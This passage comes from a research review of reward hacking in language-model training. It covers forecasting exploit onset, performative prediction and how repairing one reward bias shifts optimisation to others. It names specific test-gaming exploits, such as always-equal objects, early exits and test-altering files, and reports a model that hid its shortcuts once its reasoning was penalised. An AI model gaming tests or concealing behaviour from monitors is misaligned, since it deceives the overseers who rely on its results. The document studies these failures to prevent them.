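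where α and β depend on the outcomes just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on a prompt. The term β adds a push that can come from other prompts, so an exploit that succeeds on one problem can spread to the rest. SimHack learns the strength of these effects from completed runs.

The program actually applies this rule to log-odds. For each prompt, it starts from ln(probability of an exploit ÷ probability of anything else) and adds an offset Δ, which begins at zero. Leaving out a smoothing term, each step changes the offset to

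Δ_new = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

where η is the learning rate, and A and b play the roles of α and β.

Cost enters this formula through the starting log-odds, which for a rare exploit are roughly the negative of its cost if honest solutions are rare too. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% starts at about −6.9, so Δ has to reach 6.9 before the exploit is as common as failure. With ηb fixed at 0.1 and A at zero, that would take about 69 steps. If ηA were 0.02, the gains would compound and it would take about 44 steps. In a real run, b changes from step to step and depends on which exploits happen to appear.

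Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model under one recipe, then predicted onset for the 4B model under eight recipes. To check the predictions, they trained the 4B model ten times under each recipe. They also tested the simple alternative of using five of the real runs to predict the other five.

| Method | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
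| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator could beat real runs because onset varies so much that five runs give a poor estimate of the median. For one recipe, with a low learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because no run reached onset before training ended. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for real runs. SimHack was only slightly better at predicting early onsets, with a loss at the 20th percentile of 7.9%, against 8.3% for real runs. Early onsets may matter more to a developer who wants to stop a run before exploits take over.

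The method takes little compute once the first runs exist. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. SimHack also needs the starting probabilities. To get these in the Overwrite environment, the researchers sampled about a million outputs from each untrained model.

They then designed several orders of training prompts by hand, used the simulator to select the four that looked best, and trained on them. On average, onset came 96.6% later than under four ordinary orders, such as random or easiest first. Before onset, the share of correct solutions without exploits was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The researchers did not report training on the orders that SimHack rejected, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the simulator's selection and how much from the hand-made designs.

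SimHack predicts when a known exploit will take over, but it cannot find a new one. It needs a program that detects the exploit, completed runs in the same environment, and a new recipe that draws on the same set of prompts.

### Why a higher starting rate can mean a later onset

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial exploit rate could take much longer to reach onset than a model with a lower one. This need not contradict Prime Intellect's results for the six words, because Prime Intellect compared exploits using the same starting model, task and recipe, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes. Cost can rank exploits within one set of conditions without predicting when they will reach onset in another.

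Under Geodesic's rule, an exploit can get a larger push in a model that starts out using it less often. Suppose one model uses an exploit in 1% of attempts and solves the task honestly in 69%, with a reward of 1 for each. Its average reward is 0.70, so the exploit's advantage is 0.30 and its push is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. A weaker model uses the exploit in 0.5% of attempts and solves the task honestly in only 1.5%. Its average reward is 0.02, so the exploit's advantage is 0.98 and its push is 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0049.

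The same reasoning may explain why reward hacking began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hardest problems for the end, when few honest solutions remain to compete with exploits.

Exploits also appeared earlier when there were more attempts per prompt, because training had more chances to find a rare exploit. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing it and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance, even though the exploit's cost is the same in both cases.

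In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started from the same policy ended with very different behaviour, depending on what they happened to sample in the first few steps. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced this variation. Even a perfect forecast would therefore have to give a range of steps in which an exploit might first appear.

The simulations also suggest that making an exploit rarer before training may only delay it. Geodesic considered a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks and has an exploit that always works. When the exploit was rare enough at the start, the model learned to work honestly first. With enough further training, it switched to the exploit, which still earned more reward.

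### Tricks that work everywhere

The Lazy loophole is harder to predict from cost. An honest attempt with a mistake in it and a list of hard-coded answers can both pass the examples in the prompt without solving the problem, and so earn full reward. Before training, mistaken attempts were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet Deng and colleagues found that hard-coding eventually dominated. Ranking the two behaviours by cost would have wrongly predicted that mistaken attempts would dominate.

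A likely reason is that hard-coding works on almost any problem with examples. A mistaken program passes only when its mistake happens not to matter, and learning that mistake does not help on the next problem. The earlier theories in which the more common behaviour keeps its lead cover one prompt at a time, so they leave out this advantage. SimHack includes it through β. Deng and colleagues used β to rank training prompts by how strongly an exploit on each spreads to others, and the highest-ranked prompts produced hard-coding or similar shortcuts.

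*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy mathematical model, applies the same idea to reward-seeking. Whether a general habit of reasoning about reward beats separate habits for each training environment depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start, how much more reward it earns, how quickly it improves with practice, and how well it transfers between environments. In the model, training on more varied environments can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

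The rule p · a gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose training covers 100 environments equally. A general trick has a probability of 0.1% in each, and what the model learns in one transfers fully to the others. A local trick has a probability of 5% but works in only one environment. If their advantages are equal, the general trick gets a total push of 100 × 0.1% = 10% at the start, compared with 5% for the local trick. Transfer to N environments in effect lowers a trick's cost by ln N nats. Here that reduction is 4.6 nats, which exceeds the 3.9 nats (ln 50) by which the general trick's cost is higher than the local trick's.

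Full transfer is an extreme assumption, and *Physics of RL* presents its own model as a source of hypotheses to test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this line of work into Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models. An exploit is a trait in this sense, so the framework could help separate the effect of the exploit's starting frequency from the effects of reward and transfer.

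### Asking the model about its grader

Another way to forecast exploits is to track what the model understands as it trains. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete test suite. The tests had three known exploits: a program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail, or add a file that changes how the tests run.

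At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it three questions about each:

- Does the program solve the task?
- Would a limited evaluator accept it?
- Is there a specific way in which it could pass without solving the task?

Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs whose three answers all got at least 4.

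The probe score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before the model's own exploit rate reached a sustained 25% at step 164. More usefully for forecasting, the score also distinguished between checkpoints that were behaving alike. The table covers 200 checkpoints from before the exploit rate reached a sustained 25% and shows their exploit rate 20 steps later.

| Exploit rate at the checkpoint | Low probe score | Medium probe score | High probe score |
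|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint with few exploits and a high score therefore went on to exploit more than a checkpoint that already exploited often but had a low score. This is good evidence that the exploit rate alone can miss an approaching takeover. But the comparison does not control for the training step. High scores tend to come later in training, closer to the takeover, so the step number might predict the takeover almost as well as the score does.

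The model's written reasoning gave less warning. It left out about a third of the understanding of exploits that the direct questions brought out.

The probe score was less reliable for comparing models, since a model can understand an exploit without using it. In one comparison, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score (0.82) but used exploits in only 48% of attempts, less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

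Beigi and colleagues also tested what happens when some exploits stop working. At about step 180, when the exploit rate was 40%, they made copies of the model and continued training each with two of the three exploits blocked. After 60 more steps, the exploit rate was between 49% and 61%, depending on which exploit still worked, and that exploit made up 85% to 91% of the total. The model's answers about the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began to use that exploit more. This fits the idea that a policy moves to an available exploit, but it does not show whether cost decides which one, since each copy had only one working exploit.

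In another version, the researchers replaced the faulty tests with the complete ones for 80 steps. The exploit rate fell to 3%, while the probe score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests, exploits returned to 25% of attempts within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from the start of the original run. They link the quick return to the understanding still detected by the probe. The starting frequency may also explain it, since an exploit at a rate of 3% has a cost of 3.5 nats, presumably much less than before any training. A fairer comparison would count the original run's steps from when it first passed 3%.

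### What each method can forecast

All of these methods start from a behaviour someone has already identified. The table also includes EleutherAI's importance sampling. Its early estimates were far too low, but their trend was informative.

| Method | Question | What it predicts | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting frequency, as in Prime Intellect's test | Which | The order in which known exploits take over under one recipe | A list of exploits and samples from the reference policy |
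| Importance sampling, by EleutherAI | Which | Whether a type of exploit will pass a rate of 10% | Examples of the exploit and several early checkpoints |
| SimHack, by Deng and colleagues | When | The range of likely onset steps, and which recipes reach onset first | A known loophole, a detector, earlier runs in the same environment, and samples from the starting model |
| Probe score, by Beigi and colleagues | When and how much | The exploit rate about 20 steps ahead | Examples of known exploits and checkpoints from the run itself |
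| Trait Selection Decomposition, by Apollo Research | How much | Which training pressures make a trait more common | A trait whose frequency researchers can measure during training |

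## What happens after an exploit is closed

Developers who find an exploit usually change the reward and train again, but the new policy may move to the next easiest exploit. Tests on a fixed set of outputs can't rule this out, because they don't measure how often the reference policy would produce each alternative. Samples from the reference policy or a short trial run can supply part of that information.

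### Predictions that change the outcome

People can make a prediction wrong by acting on it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts public health measures and later looks wrong because of them. Suppose 100,000 people would fall ill if nobody acted, and people prevent one case for every two predicted. A forecast of 100,000 then leads to 50,000 cases. Revising the forecast to 50,000 leads to 75,000 cases, and revising it to 75,000 leads to 62,500. Repeated revisions converge on about 66,700, the only forecast that matches the number of cases after people respond to it.

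Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let D(θ) be the data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the model's loss. A model θ_S is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

θ_S = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ_S)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data counts:

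θ_O = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. Retraining no longer changes such a model, but the model may still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies cases where retraining converges to the worst model available.

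For example, suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, and using the model makes the outcome z average 0.75θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks towards zero. With the model's effect on z included, however, the average loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0, where it equals 0.

A developer who repairs a reward until the policy's outputs show no more faults may be in a similar position. The developer may have stopped changing the reward only because the people rating the outputs cannot see the remaining exploit.

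The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) classifies both algorithmic recourse and adversarial attacks as performative prediction. If enough people make the same change to their features, the model's owner has a reason to retrain.

### Advice that survives retraining

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, return to the employer who predicts programming skill partly from GitHub activity. If the employer advises rejected applicants to be more active, some will use tools that post contributions automatically. Once many applicants do this, activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may ignore it and again reject applicants who followed the advice.

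The employer retrains the model on a mixture of original applicants and people who followed the advice. König and colleagues call recourse performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts the profiles the old model accepted, whatever the proportions of the mixture. Recourse is therefore valid if retraining leaves the model unchanged or changes it without turning acceptances into rejections.

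Advice is sure to remain valid if, among people with the same features, knowing who followed it does not help to predict who is qualified. If there are no hidden common causes, König and colleagues prove that only two things can break this condition:

- The advice changes an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity.
- The decision or the advice depends on an effect of the outcome, even if the advice is to change a cause.

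The second is less obvious. In their example, half of the applicants have a degree, and every applicant has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and those without one if it exceeds 0.55. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are active. The employer accepts applicants with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects those with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

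All the rejected applicants have autonomy below 0.55. If they all earn a degree, only the 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, but all their applications now look the same as those of the original graduates. If they make up 20% of the new data, only 43% of the people with this profile are qualified. A model with a threshold of 50% then rejects everyone with the profile, including the original graduates, even though the advice was to change a real cause of skill.

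The problem disappears if the hidden influences change between the two decisions, as a patient's mood might from one day to the next. It also disappears in many common models, including linear ones with additive noise, where the features are as informative about those influences after the change as before. In both cases, recourse that changes only the causes of the outcome remains valid.

König and colleagues tested three kinds of recourse in five simulated settings and in one based on records of first-year college grades. They set the effort each change required so that changing an effect was more attractive than changing a cause. In the college setting, retraining cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or standard causal recourse. Retraining did not change the acceptance rate in any setting for people who had followed improvement-focused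 recourse, the method from König's earlier paper. The college results come from a causal model fitted to the records, and no real students followed the advice.

### Exploits that should expire

Reward designers want exploits to stop working after retraining, while lenders want recourse to keep working. Retraining can stop an exploit because gaming weakens the correlation that the exploit relies on. If a policy pads its answers and raters see that the padding adds nothing, a reward model trained on those ratings should stop rewarding padding. Avasarala and colleagues make the same point about lending, where recourse that ignores causes can stop working once the lender retrains its model.

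The validity condition also suggests a test for gaming. Developers could compare equally scored answers from the reference policy and the optimised policy. If the optimised policy's answers are worse, its scores overstate its quality. In the earlier essay example, suppose κ is 1 and knowledge and polish vary independently by the same amount. An essay written in response to the score then has, on average, about 0.19 points less knowledge than an earlier essay with the same score.

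Lenders eventually find out who repaid, but reward designers have less feedback to learn from. A reward model learns from raters' judgments, so retraining it will not remove flattery that also fools the raters. Because a verifier isn't trained, someone has to edit it, as in the repair loops that also check whether legitimate solutions still pass.

Closing an exploit may also take reward away from honest work, as when the original graduates lost their acceptance. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave higher scores to answers with numbered steps, even when the answers were wrong. If a policy learned to add numbered steps to wrong answers, a retrained reward model might penalise numbered steps even where they help.

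### The next cheapest exploit

This example uses the earlier hard coding prompt, with β = 0.1, and adds a second exploit. The reference policy uses exploit A in 1% of attempts, exploit B in 0.1% and an honest solution in 0.01%. Always using one of these behaviours requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of 4.6, 6.9 or 9.2 nats, respectively. All three earn a reward of 1, and a failure earns 0. The table shows how often the optimal policy uses each behaviour after different repairs.

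| Repair | Exploit A | Exploit B | Honest solution | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| A becomes 100 times rarer in the reference policy | 8% | 80% | 8% | 4% |
| A earns nothing | Under 0.1% | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| A and B earn nothing | 0.3% | Under 0.1% | 69% | 31% |
| A earns nothing, and honest solutions become 100 times commoner in the reference policy | Under 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 0.4% |

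The second row raises the cost of A from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, which makes B the lowest-cost way to earn the reward. Removing A's reward has much the same effect. A developer who tracks only A would see its share fall from 90% to almost nothing, while the total share of exploits falls only from 99% to 87%. Similarly, when Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits available to a model they trained, it turned to the third.

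An honest solution is more common than a given exploit in the optimal policy when

honest reward − β · honest cost > exploit's reward − β · exploit's cost

If the rewards are equal, the honest solution must require fewer nats than any exploit still open. Developers can close every exploit that requires less than 9.2 nats. If they close only A, they could instead get the honest solution below 6.9 nats, or use a check that withholds more than 0.23 of B's reward on average.

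Even if honest work is easier to reach than any single exploit, exploits may be more common overall. For example, if the honest solution starts at 0.01% and twenty exploits each start at 0.005%, the exploits together are ten times as common as the honest solution.

Making honest work easier reduces every exploit's share of attempts, even for exploits that nobody has found. In the last row of the table, B still earns full reward but accounts for only 9% of attempts. Developers might get this effect by first training the reference policy on worked solutions, although that training could also make the exploits easier or harder.

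A penalty can also make a behaviour harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Removing one bias from a reward

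Exploits in reward models are often biases, such as a preference for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where repairing one bias shifts optimisation onto another. They define a list of measurable features φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and an audit distribution, which is the set of outputs on which developers check the reward. The best linear fit of the reward to the features on those outputs gives each feature a coefficient g.

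A single-bias repair is any change to the reward that brings the coefficient g_i of the targeted feature closer to zero. The standard version is

repaired reward(x, y) = r(x, y) − g_i · φ_i(x, y)

If the fit shows that a reward adds two points for every 100 words, the repair subtracts the same amount. This brings g_i to zero on the audit distribution and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The repair is therefore guaranteed to pass an audit of the targeted bias.

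Lamparth and colleagues judge the outcome of closing an exploit by comparing the optimal policies for the original and repaired rewards. They check whether the average true reward changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if changing it while holding the other features fixed does not affect the true reward.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
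|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Did not change | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Repairs whose outcome depends on the choice of audit distribution form a separate class. For example, a length correction might succeed when fitted to human ratings but overcorrect when fitted to a language model's ratings.

The definition of "substitution" also includes a decrease in another spurious feature. For example, a length penalty that made answers less flattering and less accurate would be a harmful substitution, even though no new bias had replaced the old one.

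### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested a repair by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading reward model that had given gibberish high scores, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each λ value (0, 4 and 8).

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
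|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The AUC here compares the confidence of correct answers with that of wrong ones. With the stronger penalty, the model gave shorter answers, was wrong more often on open-ended questions and still became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had almost no effect on accuracy or confidence, so the penalty probably caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence.

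Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They attribute it to reward models scoring hedged answers lower and to a length penalty that further discourages hedging. That is plausible, but they did not measure whether confidence raised the reward for the trained policies' answers. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so some of the harm could be overcorrection.

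The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without it had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. With λ = 4, length returned roughly to its starting level, and the loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish clearly from chance. λ = 8 did clear harm and made answers shorter than before training. Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing a harmful repair at partial strength. If a weaker version helps, the full repair was too strong, but if no strength helps, the repair may have removed something useful.

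Other evidence suggests that when one exploit is closed, optimization can shift to many others. Miao and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that a similar length penalty produced a policy that refused too many requests. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same Skywork reward model and found that, of 17 attributes tested, it rewarded 10 that a language-model judge rated negatively. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

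Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not significantly change sycophancy in their training runs.

### What a fixed audit leaves out

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the audit distribution can always distinguish successful repairs, substitutions and overcorrections. This holds for accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every output in the audit.

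The proof uses answers with three normally distributed features, here called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the proxy reward is

length + confidence + quality

The repair removes length. In the audit data the three features are independent, so the repair looks perfect. But in the answers of the reference policy, length may be correlated with the other features. The optimal policy for a linear reward with weights w shifts the average features by Σw/β, where Σ is the reference policy's covariance matrix. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of each other feature by

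−(its covariance with length)/β

The table applies this to four reference policies, with β = 1 and every feature's variance equal to 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
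| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the repair and the audit data are the same in every row, so the audit scores are too. Knowing the true reward doesn't help because the missing information is about the reference policy. The original proof uses positive correlations with confidence in the second and third cases, which makes confidence fall. If the sign is reversed, the argument still holds and gives cases in which a second bias grows.

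A corresponding theorem states that an auditor can identify the outcome from the outputs of two policies, one optimised for the original reward and one for the repaired reward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcome classes depend on averages over those outputs. The auditor still needs the true reward and a complete list of spurious features. With a partial list, the auditor can conclude at most that no listed feature changed.

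The impossibility result depends on the audit data differing from the reference policy's outputs. If the audit uses samples from the reference policy and β is known, an auditor can weight each sample by exp(r/β), the factor in the formula for the optimal policy. The weighted averages estimate what the optimised policy would do. This works poorly when the optimised policy relies on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, as it does with a rare exploit.

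Published repairs seldom come with the necessary evidence. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing biases in preference training and found none that could certify a successful repair:

- In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, two of them in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
- Twelve reported higher true reward in actual policies but did not track enough other features.
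- Thirteen did not measure the change in a policy's true reward.

"Reward Hacking as Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse" includes tests of a length correction by Huang and colleagues. When answers to many prompts were pooled, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one reward model, best-of-64 accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The activation repair by Fein and colleagues did better, improving results on general prompts with four of the five reward models. Fein is also an author of the new paper.

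The same limit applies to He and colleagues' repairs, which they tested on benchmarks with fixed answers. Liu and colleagues provide the right kind of evidence because they measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy in trained policies.

### Recourse tools, best-of-n and trial runs

A recourse tool that edits a fixed set of responses can also audit repairs by testing whether an edit still raises the reward. Predicting the policy's next exploit requires both the reward changes and each exploit's probability under the reference policy. With these, developers can recalculate the optimal policy after every repair, as in the table of exploits A and B, but the calculation covers only exploits they have already found.

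Removing a bias often also reduces the spread of the rewards, which acts like a higher β. Developers therefore need to measure both the spread and ranking accuracy before and after the repair.

Best-of-n sampling tests the repaired reward on outputs that the reference policy produces. Suppose exploit A earns nothing and developers run best-of-64 on 500 prompts like the hard one. Exploit B, which occurs in 0.1% of outputs, would appear on about 31 prompts, and an exploit that occurs in 0.01% would appear on about three. One that occurs once in a million outputs would probably not appear.

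Best-of-64 would therefore detect B but select it on only about 6% of prompts, whereas the optimal policy would choose it on 87% of attempts. Weighting the samples by exp(r/β) can correct this only if each prompt has enough samples. With 32,000 samples from a single prompt, B would appear about 32 times and the estimate would be close to 87%. With 64 samples per prompt, most prompts would have no example of B to weight.

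A short training run can go further, because it reinforces the exploits it samples and can spread them from one prompt to another. But it may miss exploits that emerge late, as Qwen's repository exploits did.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can also give different results for the same reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Fixed benchmarks are therefore informative, but less so for reinforcement learning, the method developers mostly use.

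Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair on at least two reference policies from different model families, using best-of-n or a short training run. They advise developers to track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For a coding verifier, the equivalent would be tracking every known class of exploit after each repair, along with the share of passing solutions that are honest. That share would also reveal exploits outside the known classes, if the honesty check does not rely on the repaired verifier.
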